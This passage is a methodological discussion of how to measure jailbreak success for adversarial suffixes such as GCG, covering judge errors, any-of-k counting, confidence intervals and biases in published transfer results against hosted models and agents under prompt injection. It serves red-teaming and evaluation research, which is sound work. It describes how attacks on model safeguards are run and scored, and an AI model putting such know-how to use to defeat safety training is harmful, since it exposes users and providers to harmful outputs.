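The team used two kinds of follow-up. Unrelated follow-ups were other harmful requests, and the team used 10 for each first request, whether or not the first turn had succeeded. Related follow-ups asked for more about the first answer, so the team used them only after a success, with 11 for each.

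In one set of tests, researchers sent GCG suffixes made on Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Claude 3 Sonnet, then available only as a hosted model. The suffixes succeeded on 5.63% of requests in the first turn. In the second turn, the success rate was 11.28% for unrelated follow-ups and 15.00% for related ones.

The three rates have different denominators, so they don't show that the suffix became more effective as the conversation went on. The first covers 320 requests, the second covers 3,200, and the third covers only follow-ups to the roughly 18 requests that had already succeeded. The judges also differed, with a classifier trained for HarmBench scoring the unrelated follow-ups and Claude 3 Sonnet scoring the related ones, including its own replies. Claude 3 Sonnet's harmfulness labels agreed fairly well with the team's on 100 examples, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement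 and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

More seriously, the second turn had no control. Yang and colleagues didn't ask the follow-ups after the same first request without a suffix, or as opening messages. Claude 3 Sonnet might have answered about 11% of the unrelated follow-ups even without the suffix.

Another of their results suggests that the first exchange did matter. In 7.52% of cases, the first turn failed and the second succeeded. If this is a share of all 3,200 conversations, unrelated follow-ups succeeded about 8% of the time after a failed first turn and about 67% of the time after a successful one. The 67% figure depends on very few first requests and is hard to reconcile with the 15% for related follow-ups, which also came after successes. Even if it's accurate, the higher rate could be due to the suffix still in the history, the harmful answer that followed it, or both.

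Yang and colleagues also count the requests that failed in the first turn but succeeded as an unrelated follow-up in at least one conversation. For GCG on Claude 3 Sonnet, this gain was 9.38%. They call it a "free lunch" because it needs no new search for a suffix, though it does need more queries to the model. If the follow-ups came evenly from the same 320 requests, each request had about ten chances to succeed. On the two models where the team raised the number of follow-ups from 10 to 200, the gain almost doubled, as one would expect if some of it came from repeated attempts.

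A test of longer conversations shows another problem with denominators. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the reported success rate is 3.75% in the second turn and 78.32% in the third. The third-turn rate seems to include only conversations in which the attack had succeeded in the second. If so, the attack succeeded in both turns in about 2.9% of all conversations, and the higher rate doesn't mean that the model became that much more vulnerable.

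None of these studies isolates the effect of an adversarial suffix in a multi-turn test of a hosted model. A tester could do this by storing the conversation history on the client and replaying it, with the same follow-up sent in several contexts.

| Context | First message | First reply | What comparing it with the row above would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | — |
| 2 | Request without a suffix | A fixed compliant reply | Effect of the earlier exchange |
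| 3 | The same request with a random string | The same reply | Effect of adding odd text |
| 4 | The same request with the suffix | The same reply | Effect of the optimised string |

The tester would need many pairs of requests and follow-ups, since any one pair could be unusual. The random string should have about as many tokens as the suffix. The tester would also need a live test to measure how often the suffix produces a compliant first reply. If that happens in only 2% of conversations, even a large effect in the second turn would add few successes overall.

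## Deciding whether a reply counts as a success

In a suffix test, the judge's mistakes go straight into the success rate. The table compares the four kinds of judge that testers use.

| Judge | Input | Output | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase matching | The reply | Success if the reply contains no listed phrase | Counts empty promises, off-topic answers and gibberish as successes; misses answers that open with an apology |
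| Classifier or language model | Usually the request and the reply | A yes or no, or a score | Accepts replies that only sound harmful; results vary with the model and its instructions |
| Human reader | The request, the reply and written guidelines | A label or a score | Readers disagree about partial answers and may not know whether instructions would work |
| Check of an agent's actions | The state of the agent's environment after the run | A yes or no | Misses any harm that the program wasn't written to detect |

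### Compliance and useful harmful content

A model can agree enthusiastically to a request and still give the attacker nothing useful. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier paper that claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4 by translating requests into Scots Gaelic. That paper showed the start of one alarming reply. When Souly and colleagues repeated the attack and read the replies in full, they found mostly empty or incoherent text.

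A short token limit can also make a refusal look like a success. Some replies open with agreement and refuse a few paragraphs later, so if the limit cuts the reply off before the refusal, the judge reads only the agreement. This is another reason to count cut-off replies separately.

The StrongREJECT judge scores usefulness as well as willingness:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

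Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A language model rates the reply from 1 to 5 on how specific it is and how convincing it is, and the software rescales each rating to between 0 and 1. A reply rated 2 for specific and 4 for convincing gets (0.25 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.5. An enthusiastic reply with no content gets 0, the same as a refusal. Neither rating directly tests whether the information is true, so a confident wrong answer could score well.

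The difference between willingness and usefulness matters because jailbreaks seem to make models less capable. Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in other models tended to lower both the quality of Dolphin's answers and GPT-4o's score on ordinary exam questions.

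A test of whether a suffix defeats a model's safety training should count every reply that complies, even if the answer is poor, while a test of how much the suffix would help a criminal should count only replies with useful content. The two rates can differ widely, because a small model might comply with every request but lack the knowledge to help anyone.

### Refusal phrases

Phrase matching searches a reply for expressions such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". It takes very little compute and always gives the same label to the same text, but it badly overstates success. In the 2025 experiments by Tan and colleagues, it gave GCG a success rate of 93.3% on the smallest Qwen model and 68.7% on the small Llama model, while GPT-4o classified only 62.6% and 39.9% of the same attacks as successes. The team didn't check GPT-4o against human readers, so the gap of about 30 points shows how much the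 two methods disagree, not the exact error of either.

The method failed almost completely on GPT-OSS-20B, whose reasoning rarely contains a stock refusal phrase, so a refusal could easily pass as a success.

Phrase matching can also make a new attack look better than it is. Tan and colleagues added more randomness to GCG's search. On the Llama model, the phrase-matching rate rose from 68.7% to 73.6%, but GPT-4o's count stayed about the same. The rise is no larger than the usual spread between runs, so it may be noise.

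### Classifiers and language models

A moderation classifier looks for harmful content in the reply but doesn't check whether the reply answers the request. It can therefore flag toxic language in a useless reply and miss a dangerous answer that is politely worded. Other judges compare the reply with the request. They should receive the original request without the suffix, because the suffix can distort the judge's output as well as the target's.

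Souly and colleagues compared nine automated judges' scores with human scores for 1,361 replies. The table shows five of the judges. The average error is the mean of the judge's score minus the human score, with both scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The rank correlation measures how closely the judge's ranking of jailbreaks by strength on GPT-3.5 matched the human ranking, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical).

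| Judge | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase matching | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 with a harmfulness scale | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench's classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT's scoring guide | +0.01 | 0.85 |

The negative correlation for phrase matching is a worse problem than its high average, because a constant error would leave the ranking of attacks intact. Here, the attacks that produced the fewest refusal phrases tended to be the less harmful ones. This comparison comes from StrongREJECT, which included its own evaluator, but the competing HarmBench classifier did nearly as well.

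*JailbreakBench* (2024) ran a similar comparison on 300 labelled replies. Phrase matching agreed with the labels 56.0% of the time, the safety classifier Llama Guard 72.0% and HarmBench's classifier 78.3%. The benchmark adopted Llama-3-70B as its judge because it performed about as well as GPT-4 and has public weights, which a provider can't change without notice. Its rules forbid entrants from using that judge to develop an attack or defence, since they might optimise for the judge's mistakes.

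More recently, Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six judging methods on two sets of human-labelled replies. JADES, which breaks a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, was the most accurate on both, at 92.3% and 95.2%. The JADES team built the first set, but the developers of a rival judge built the second, so JADES probably didn't come first only because it was tested on its own team's data. HarmBench's classifier reached 88.3% on the first set, ten percentage points higher than in *JailbreakBench*, so a judge's accuracy evidently depends on the replies it labels.

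*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on much harder material. The team attacked four open models with five methods, including GCG, and collected human labels for 6,642 replies. Human labelers considered 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. The paper's text attaches its percentages to the wrong groups. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four automated judges did only slightly better than chance on average.

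Judges may be more useful on a whole test log than they were in this study. A version of the StrongREJECT judge had already labeled every reply in the study harmful, which removed the plain refusals that are easiest to classify. But mistakes on the remaining, more difficult replies inflate a success rate, and 78% of that judge's harmful labels in the sample were wrong.

The large number of attempts helps explain why a judge with almost no average error in 2024 could do so badly here. The Best-of-N attack sends up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each request. A judge that wrongly marks one harmless reply in a thousand as harmful would make about ten such errors in 10,000 harmless replies, and one is enough to count the attack on that request as a success. When *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrected for such errors in one comparison, Best-of-N fell from the most successful attack to the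 least.

Using several judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In the same study, nearly all the judges sometimes agreed on the wrong verdict. The choice of judge can also change the result considerably. In *MultiBreak*, the success rates from two judges differed by about 30% for each of two target models.

### Human readers

Researchers usually treat human labels as the truth when they validate an automated judge, but readers also need to know what the labelers counted as success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted partial compliance as harmful, whether or not the instructions would work. Mu also counted partial successes. Under a stricter definition, the same judges would have had different error rates.

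Readers disagree even with shared guidelines. The three people who labelled one of Mu's datasets had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.823, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This is good agreement, but some of a judge's apparent mistakes may still be cases where reasonable people differ.

Cost is the other limit. Souly and colleagues spent their whole labelling budget of $2,500 on those 1,361 replies. Five people scored each reply, and the median was the final score. Their work was easier because the requests had been chosen to have answers that someone could verify online. Requests that need specialist knowledge would be harder to score, since a layperson may not notice that plausible instructions are useless.

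### Checking what an agent did

When the target is an agent, a program can check what the agent did, as in the prompt injection tests by Hofer and colleagues. A promise to send an email doesn't count as a success unless the agent sends it.

Such a check detects the action it covers precisely, but nothing else. If the attacker wanted an email sent to one address and the agent leaked the same information to another, the check could record a failed attack. It also records a failed attack when the agent asks for more details instead of acting, as GPT-5 often did, although a careless user might have told the agent to go ahead.

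Hofer and colleagues compared these checks with GPT-5-mini, which had rated the agent's first response during their search for attacks. Recall is the share of real successes that a judge detects, and precision is the share of its reported successes that are real. GPT-5-mini had 100% recall on both models in the table, but its precision was 52.3% on Qwen3-4B and 29.4% on GPT-5. The counts below, for 1,000 trials, follow from the published percentages.

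| Outcome | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Real success, labelled a success | 514 | 59 |
| Failure, labelled a success | 469 | 141 |
| Failure, labelled a failure | 17 | 800 |
| Real success, labelled a failure | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 53.1% | 85.9% |

On replies from Qwen3-4B, GPT-5-mini labelled almost everything a success, including about 97% of the failures. On replies from GPT-5, it wrongly accepted only 15% of the failures, but its precision was lower because real successes were so rare that false ones outnumbered them by more than two to one. Its labels would have given a success rate of 20%, when the real rate was about 6%.

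The 85.9% accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because a judge that labelled every trial a failure would have been right 94.1% of the time on GPT-5 without finding any successful attacks.

Unlike the check, GPT-5-mini was instructed to reward signs that the agent intended to follow the attacker, including partial progress, because this helps a search improve its prompts. It could therefore give a high rating to an agent that announced an action but failed to carry it out. The comparison is good evidence against using such ratings as a final success rate, but it isn't a fair measure of how well GPT-5-mini could judge completed actions.

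### How a judge can have high agreement and low precision

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) reports a much better result. The team used Llama-3-70B with JailbreakBench's instructions to judge four small open models' replies to GCG suffixes. A research assistant checked 2,000 replies and agreed with the judge on 98.65% of them.

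This is compatible with Hofer and colleagues' result. Ball and colleagues' judge classified a text that the assistant could also read, while GPT-5-mini's early rating was compared with what an agent later did. Also, one team reports agreement, which counts every correct label, including those for easy refusals, while the other reports precision, which covers only the replies that the judge called successes.

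The proportion of successes among the replies also matters. Ball and colleagues used the judge's own labels to choose a sample of 557 apparent successes and 1,443 apparent failures. In some of their experiments on a small Llama model, successes made up less than 2% of the trials. A hypothetical judge with 95% sensitivity and a 4% false-positive rate (the share of real failures that it calls successes) illustrates the effect such a difference can have.

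| Share of real successes | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.5% | 96.0% |
| 2% | 96.0% | 32.6% |

The judge is equally good in both rows. When successes become rare, its accuracy rises slightly, but two-thirds of the successes it reports are false.

Ball and colleagues' 98.65% agreement rate leaves 27 disagreements, and they don't report how many were false successes and how many were missed successes. If all 27 were false successes, the judge's precision in the sample would still be about 95%. If all were missed successes, about 1.9% of the apparent failures would be real successes. With that error rate, an experiment with a measured success rate of 1.45% would have a true rate of about 3.3%. The agreement rate suggests that the judge is generally reliable, but not that it can measure such low success rates accurately.

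### Correcting the success rate

A tester who knows a judge's error rates can correct for them. The observed rate combines the real successes that the judge detects with the failures that it wrongly accepts:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging this gives

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

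Suppose a judge with a false-positive rate of 4% and a sensitivity of 95% marks 6% of replies as successes. The true success rate is (0.06 − 0.04) / (0.95 − 0.04), or about 2.2%. In 1,000 trials, the judge would find 21 of the 22 real successes and count 39 failures as successes.

A small mistake about the false-positive rate makes a large difference here. The next table keeps the sensitivity at 95%.

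| False-positive rate | True rate if the judge reports 6% | True rate if the judge reports 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.3% | 62.0% |
| 4% | 2.2% | 61.5% |
| 5% | 1.1% | 61.1% |

A false-positive rate of a few per cent hardly matters when an attack works most of the time, as GCG did on many open models in 2023. On current hosted models, it can account for most of the measured successes. Hofer and colleagues checked the agents' actions and measured success rates below 2% for borrowed suffixes on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With a judge that has a 4% false-positive rate, the measured success rate would be about 4% even for a suffix that never worked.

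Some judges in current use have much higher error rates. The group of automated judges used in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe replies and missed 16.4% of hazardous ones, the best balance among the groups tested. If those error rates applied to a whole test in which 40% of replies were flagged, the corrected estimate of hazardous replies would be only 4.6%. If fewer than 37.9% were flagged, the estimate would be negative. The paper warns against treating the benchmark's absolute rates as precise, and the benchmark instead grades each system against a fixed reference.

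Comparing the rates with and without the suffix has a similar advantage. If the judge's error rates are the same in both conditions, the false-positive rate cancels out of the subtraction:

true difference = observed difference / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

If the observed rate is 6% with the suffix and 4% without it, the true difference is again about 2.2 percentage points. This assumes that the judge's error rates are the same with and without the suffix, which may be false because a suffix can produce garbled or off-topic replies that are harder to classify than ordinary refusals.

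For the same reason, a judge's error rates on a published benchmark may not apply to a new test. The tester should measure them on replies from the test itself, using human readers who can't see the judge's label or whether the request had a suffix. If the judge labels 60 of 1,000 trials as successes, a person can read all 60. Suppose 21 are real, which is a precision of 35%. Multiplying the observed 6% success rate by 35% gives 2.1%, slightly below the true rate because it leaves out the successes the judge missed.

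To estimate how many successes were wrongly counted as failures, the reader also needs a random sample of the 940 apparent failures. If one reply in a sample of 200 is actually a success, it represents nearly five in the full set. That would add about half a percentage point to the success rate, which is a large correction to base on one reply.

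## Estimating a success rate from repeated trials

After a judge has labelled every reply, the tester combines the labels into a success rate, and the same labels can give very different rates depending on how they are combined. The trials have three layers: test requests, suffixes and repeats. For example, a test that sends 20 requests with each of 4 suffixes, 6 times per combination, has 480 trials.

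### Three ways to count

The mean success rate is the share of all trials that succeed. If some requests had more trials than others, the tester should calculate a rate for each request and then average those rates, so that every request counts equally. The gain is the part of the success rate that the suffix added:

gain = success rate with the suffix − baseline rate

Any-of-k success counts a request as broken if at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

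1 − (1 − p)^k

because (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k attempts fail. At p = 5%, eight tries give 33.7%.

This formula applies to a single request. For a whole benchmark, the tester has to average the result over the requests, and the average depends on how the successes are spread across them. The table compares two invented benchmarks with the same mean success rate.

| Rate | Every request succeeds 5% of the time | One request in ten succeeds 50% of the time, the rest never |
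|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Any-of-8 success | 33.7% | 10.0% |
| Successes divided by trials, if the tester stops at the first success or after eight tries | 5.0% | 1.3% |

The last row shows an easy mistake to make when a script saves money by stopping at the first success. In the second benchmark, the vulnerable requests usually succeed within two tries and drop out, while the others use all eight and so make up nearly all of the trials. The any-of-8 rate computed from such a log is still correct, but the mean is not.

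If the log has more than k attempts per request, the tester can estimate the any-of-k rate without assuming anything about p. For a request with N attempts, of which c succeeded, the estimate is

1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the log include a success. With one success in 20 attempts, the estimate for eight tries is 40%. Putting the observed 5% into the simpler formula gives 33.7%, and that shortcut tends to come out too low when averaged over many requests.

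### One attempt against 392

Two success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken the problem to a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. Enrolling more patients would not make those survival rates comparable.

The main example from Chouldechova and colleagues is a 2023 paper that compared GCG with a new attack called Generation Exploitation, which changes settings such as the temperature and leaves the request alone. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, the paper reported a success rate of 89% for the new attack and 31% for GCG. But for each request, a success for the new attack could come from any of 392 replies (8 at each of 49 settings), while GCG had only one reply. A request with only a 1% chance of success per reply would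 succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have tried 392 of the 500 suffixes GCG produced during its search.

They also repeated part of the experiment on two Llama-2 models, collecting 49 replies to each of 100 requests at every setting. The average success rate for a single reply stayed at about 20%, except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries (the any-of-k rate, with k = 49) rose with the temperature. A higher temperature made many requests less likely to succeed, but it raised others from practically zero to a small probability, which is often enough to produce a success in 49 tries.

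Anyone who reports an any-of-50 success rate for a suffix should also report the any-of-50 rate without it, because the baseline needs as many attempts as the attack. In another study that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, 17 attacks had about 50 tries per request, while the baseline had one and succeeded 31% of the time on Llama-2-7B-Chat. When Chouldechova's team sent the same 160 unmodified requests 50 times each at a temperature of 2, 83% succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 attacks had reached 88%, and many had stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Many of the requests were also fairly innocent, so resampling would look less effective on a stricter benchmark.

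### The 2023 transfer experiment

The experiment that made GCG famous is a good case for practising these distinctions. People still quote its success rates, though they describe hosted models that are long out of date.

Zou and colleagues built three suffixes from the same 25 requests, each in a separate run. The first two runs used the same source models, Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, and differed only in their random seed. The third run added two more open models, Guanaco-7B and Guanaco-13B. From each run, they kept the suffix with the lowest loss after 500 rounds. They then tested the suffixes on 388 other requests. The table shows the success rates on five hosted models.

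| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Request with an instruction to start with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
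| Any of these four prompts | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The four prompts in the last row are the three short suffixes and the long suffix made by joining them. The team tried them on each request until one worked or all four had failed.

On GPT-4, the success rate was 8.0% without a suffix, 34.5% with the better Vicuna suffix, and 46.9% if any of the four prompts worked. The better suffix's gain of 26.5 percentage points compares one attempt with one attempt. The 46.9% allows up to four attempts, so subtracting the same 8.0% from it overstates the suffixes' effect. A better control would have been to try each request with four meaningless strings of similar length, because GPT-4 ran at temperature 0 and would mostly have given the same reply if sent the plain request four times.

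The single-suffix rows also differ in how the suffix was chosen. The Vicuna row reports the better of two suffixes, possibly a different one for each model, while the row below it reports the only suffix found with the Guanaco models added to the search. Between these rows, the rate rises from 2.6% to 37.6% on Claude 1 but falls on GPT-4. Adding the Guanaco models may have caused the rise, but one run is too few to rule out luck.

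Zou and colleagues measured PaLM-2 differently from the other models in every row of the table. They set the temperature to 0 for the GPT and Claude models. For PaLM-2, they kept the default temperature of 0.9 because it made harmful replies more likely, collected eight replies to each prompt, and counted a success if any of them complied. Its 31.7% is therefore an any-of-8 rate. If every request had been equally vulnerable, a single reply would have succeeded 4.7% of the time. If the same requests had succeeded on every try, the single-reply rate would have been 31.7%. The actual single-reply rate must be between these values, so we can't tell from the table whether PaLM-2 was about as vulnerable to one attempt as GPT-4 or far less so. In the last row, PaLM-2 had up to 32 chances per request, compared with four for GPT-4.

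The extra chances can't explain all of PaLM-2's result, though. If the team scored the plain requests the same way, eight replies to each of 388 requests produced no successes.

The last row also shows that the attempts weren't independent. If they had been, just three of the prompts (with success rates of 34.5%, 29.1% and 24.2%) would together have broken about 65% of the requests on GPT-4, but all four broke only 46.9%. The prompts evidently tended to succeed on the same requests, so a tester can't calculate an any-of-k rate for several suffixes from their separate rates.

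Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. The success rate for GPT-4 is 46.9% in the table, but 53.6% and later "over 50%" in the text. Rounding can't explain this, because 46.9% of 388 requests is 182 and 53.6% is 208. For GPT-3.5, the table has 86.6% and the text 87.9%. The table's numbers are safer to quote because each row is labeled with what the team counted. The paper is also inconsistent about a chart of the open models, whose bars are the best of three suffixes according to the text and an average according to the caption.

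### How precise the rate is

A success rate from a few hundred requests is an estimate, and other requests of the same kind would have given a slightly different one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error, which measures the typical size of this variation. For a rate p from n independent trials it is

standard error = √( p × (1 − p) / n )

The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this interval is unreliable for small tests. In simulations with 100 datapoints, it contained the true value 92.5% of the time instead of 95%. With no successes, its width is zero, as if the tester were certain that the attack never works. For independent trials, they recommend the Wilson interval, which standard software can calculate:

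( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96

The better Vicuna suffix succeeded on 34.5% of 388 requests on GPT-4, with a Wilson interval of 30.0% to 39.4%. The interval assumes that the requests are independent, which is optimistic. Meade, Patel and Reddy point out in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024) that 25 of the original AdvBench instructions contain the word "bomb", and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse most of the others.

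Repeated trials make the same problem worse. Suppose the tester with 20 requests and 24 trials per request finds that two requests succeed in half of their trials and the other 18 never do. The mean success rate is 5%. Treating the 480 trials as independent gives a standard error of 1.0 percentage point, which is too small because the sample contains only 20 requests, two of which happened to be vulnerable. Another set of 20 could easily contain no vulnerable requests, or four.

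Statisticians call such groups of related trials clusters. Miller's remedy for repeated answers is to calculate one rate per request and use the spread of those rates:

standard error = (standard deviation of the requests' rates) / √(number of requests)

In the example, this is 3.4 percentage points, more than three times the naive figure. The tester can treat each group of near-duplicate requests as one cluster.

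*evalci* (2026) introduces a Python library for such calculations that takes a table of individual items and can handle repeated replies. It cites Miller for the claim that allowing for repeated sampling can more than triple the standard error. Miller's threefold increase came from a reading test with many questions about each passage, so it is evidence about related questions rather than repeated sampling. In a suffix test, the effect of repeated sampling on the standard error depends on how consistently each request succeeds or fails.

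### Resampling whole requests

For a rate with some successes and a reasonable number of requests, a cluster bootstrap is a practical way to get an interval. The tester draws requests at random, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original. The tester keeps all of each request's trials, including the baseline ones, which preserves the pairing between trials with and without the suffix. The tester then recalculates the rate or gain, repeats the process 10,000 times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The same procedure works for any-of-k rates.

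This pairing usually makes the estimate of the gain more precise, because the same requests tend to be easy in both conditions. For the 26.5-point gain on GPT-4 in 2023, a tester who ignored the pairing would calculate a standard error of 2.8 points. Accounting for the pairing would lower it to 2.2 points if every request that succeeded alone also succeeded with the suffix, but raise it to 3.0 points if no request succeeded in both conditions.

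The bootstrap can't make up for a small number of requests. In the example with two vulnerable requests out of 20, it gives an interval of 0% to 12.5%, compared with 3.4% to 7.3% for a Wilson interval that ignores clustering. The wider interval reflects the uncertainty better, but its lower end can't be right because the attack did succeed. Bowyer and colleagues found that both the bootstrap and clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow in small tests.

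They recommend a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own success probability, drawn from a distribution whose mean and spread the model also estimates. In their simulations of clustered data, only this model gave the right coverage at every sample size. They generated the data from the same kind of model, which favours it in the comparison, but the model suits repeated suffix trials well.

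The tester may need to resample suffixes as well as requests. If the claim is about one particular suffix, resampling the requests is enough. If it is about GCG as a method, each suffix is one outcome of a random search, and results can vary a lot between runs. When Meade and colleagues built three suffixes on two Llama-2 models together, two of the three got no harmful answers from either model. An average over three such runs is little help in predicting the result of the next. Meade and colleagues ask researchers to state the number of runs, and with so few it also makes sense to report each suffix's rate separately.

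### When nothing succeeds

Suppose all 480 trials fail. The true success rate could still be above zero, and the tester can calculate how high it could be before such a result would become surprising. If the trials are independent, the chance of no successes is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n. For 480 trials, the limit is 0.62%. Now suppose that each request behaves alike in all its trials, so that its 24 results are always the same. The tester then has only 20 independent observations, and the limit is 13.9%.

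If the repeats are independent draws, 0.62% is a valid limit for the average success rate on these 20 requests, even if some are more vulnerable than others. It isn't a limit for other requests of the same kind. The attack could succeed every time on a seventh of those, and a random sample of 20 would still include none of them about 5% of the time. At temperature 0, the limit isn't valid even for these 20 requests, because 24 nearly identical replies are closer to one observation than to 24.

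The results can't show how alike the trials are, because every trial had the same outcome. The clustered standard error is zero, and the bootstrap gives an interval from 0% to 0%. With its default assumptions, the Bayesian model of Bowyer and colleagues still gives a 95% upper limit of roughly 8%, but this number depends heavily on the model's prior assumptions about clustering. The simplest solution is to report both 0.6% and 14%, and state the number of requests as prominently as the number of trials.

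Software may give slightly higher upper limits for the same data. An exact two-sided 95% interval (Clopper-Pearson) leaves 2.5% in each tail, so its upper limits are 0.8% and 16.8%.

### More requests or more repeats

A tester who can afford 480 trials with a suffix has to decide how to divide them. Miller shows that the variance of the mean rate has two parts:

variance = (variance between requests + variance within requests / K) / n

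where n is the number of requests and K the number of trials for each. More repeats shrink only the second part, while more requests shrink both. The table applies this to the earlier benchmark in which one request in ten succeeds half the time.

| Requests | Trials per request | Standard error of the 5% mean rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24 | 3.4 points |
| 60 | 8 | 2.1 points |
| 160 | 3 | 1.4 points |
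| 480 | 1 | 1.0 point |

Testing 480 different requests once each is best for estimating the mean success rate, but estimating an any-of-8 rate requires at least eight trials per request. The tester therefore has to choose which rate to estimate before choosing the design.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the noise. In his example, a model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly between 0% and 100% across questions at temperature 1. At temperature 0, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, so the variation within questions disappears but the variation between questions triples. With one answer per question, the total variation stays the same, and repeating the questions can no longer reduce it.

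Miller's planning formula gives the number of requests needed to detect small differences. In one of his examples, a test needs 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of three percentage points. In another, with 198 questions and one answer each, the smallest difference the test can reliably detect is 13.2 points, and ten answers per question reduce this to 7.5. His assumptions describe ordinary benchmarks, where scores vary more than they do when an attack almost always fails, so a tester should redo the calculation with rates from a small pilot. Even so, 100 requests will rarely be enough to tell whether a suffix works 2% or 4% of the time.

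### Choices that shift the result

An interval only covers random variation. Several common choices push the rate in one direction, and more trials don't correct them.

Choosing the best suffix on the same requests that supply the final rate inflates that rate. Suppose ten suffixes all have a true success rate of 5%, and the tester tries each on 100 requests. The best of the ten will have a measured rate of about 8.6% on average, through luck alone. Testers can avoid this by choosing the suffix on one set of requests and measuring its rate on another. In the 2023 experiment, Zou and colleagues chose between only two suffixes on 388 requests, so luck would have added at most about 1.4 percentage points on GPT-4 if the two were equally good. A more serious problem is that the table omits the other suffix's results.

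The same applies to anything else the tester adjusts after seeing the target's replies. Zou and colleagues found that transfer rose during the first half of one search and then fell, so stopping before 500 rounds would sometimes have given better suffixes. A tester who chooses the stopping point by success on the target needs new requests to measure the rate. Meade and colleagues avoided this bias by choosing by the loss on the source model, which doesn't depend on the target's replies.

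Keeping only the suffixes that worked on the source model usually raises the transfer rate. Suppose a tester builds 200 suffixes, each for a different request, and 50 of them work on the source. Five of those 50 also work on the target, and so does one of the other 150. The transfer rate is 10% among the suffixes that worked on the source and 3% among all of them. The first figure is useful for studying transfer, and the second is the success rate an attacker would get from running the whole procedure. Hofer and colleagues kept only the cases in which GCG had some success on Qwen3-4B. Without this filter, their very low rates on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would probably have been even lower.

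Testers may also drop requests that the target answers without a suffix. This is reasonable, but one refusal doesn't prove that the model always refuses. If the model answers a request 20% of the time without a suffix, there is an 80% chance that it will refuse in a single check and the request will be kept. Later successes would then seem to be caused by the suffix. Testers therefore need to measure the baseline with new trials, run without the suffix after filtering.

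Meade and colleagues report the gain over the baseline but set negative values to zero. This gives a simple measure of how far a suffix breaks a model, and it makes no difference when the baseline is zero. In other cases, it can make noise look like a gain. If three suffixes have measured gains of +6, −4 and −2 points, the average is zero, but setting the negative values to zero first raises it to +2. A negative gain can also be real, as it was for the 16-bit model in the test by Agnihotri and colleagues, and setting it to zero would have hidden it.

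Unequal query budgets can have the largest effect, as with the 392 replies. Extra attempts are sometimes harder to spot. The "either place" rates from Eddoubi and colleagues, for example, allow two attempts instead of one. One member of Zou and colleagues' team had 30 seconds to reword each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all of those requests then succeeded. This fairly demonstrates what a person with a suffix could do, but the same person might have had some of that success by rewording the requests without a suffix. A comparison needs the same limit on attempts, including human ones, for every suffix, every target and the baseline.

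## How often suffixes have transferred, and why

Later tests found transfer to be much less regular than the 2023 experiment led many people to believe. They expected a suffix that breaks one model to usually break others. Reported success rates on hosted models range from 90% on GPT-3.5-Turbo to zero on GPT-5, but the studies used different attacks, source models and requests.

### Thirteen open models in 2024

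Meade and colleagues built new suffixes using three sets of source models from the 2023 paper and tested them on 13 open models. Six of these (two each from the Gemma, Llama-2 and Starling families) were trained with preference optimisation, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse replies. The other seven, including Vicuna and Guanaco, had no safety training of this kind.

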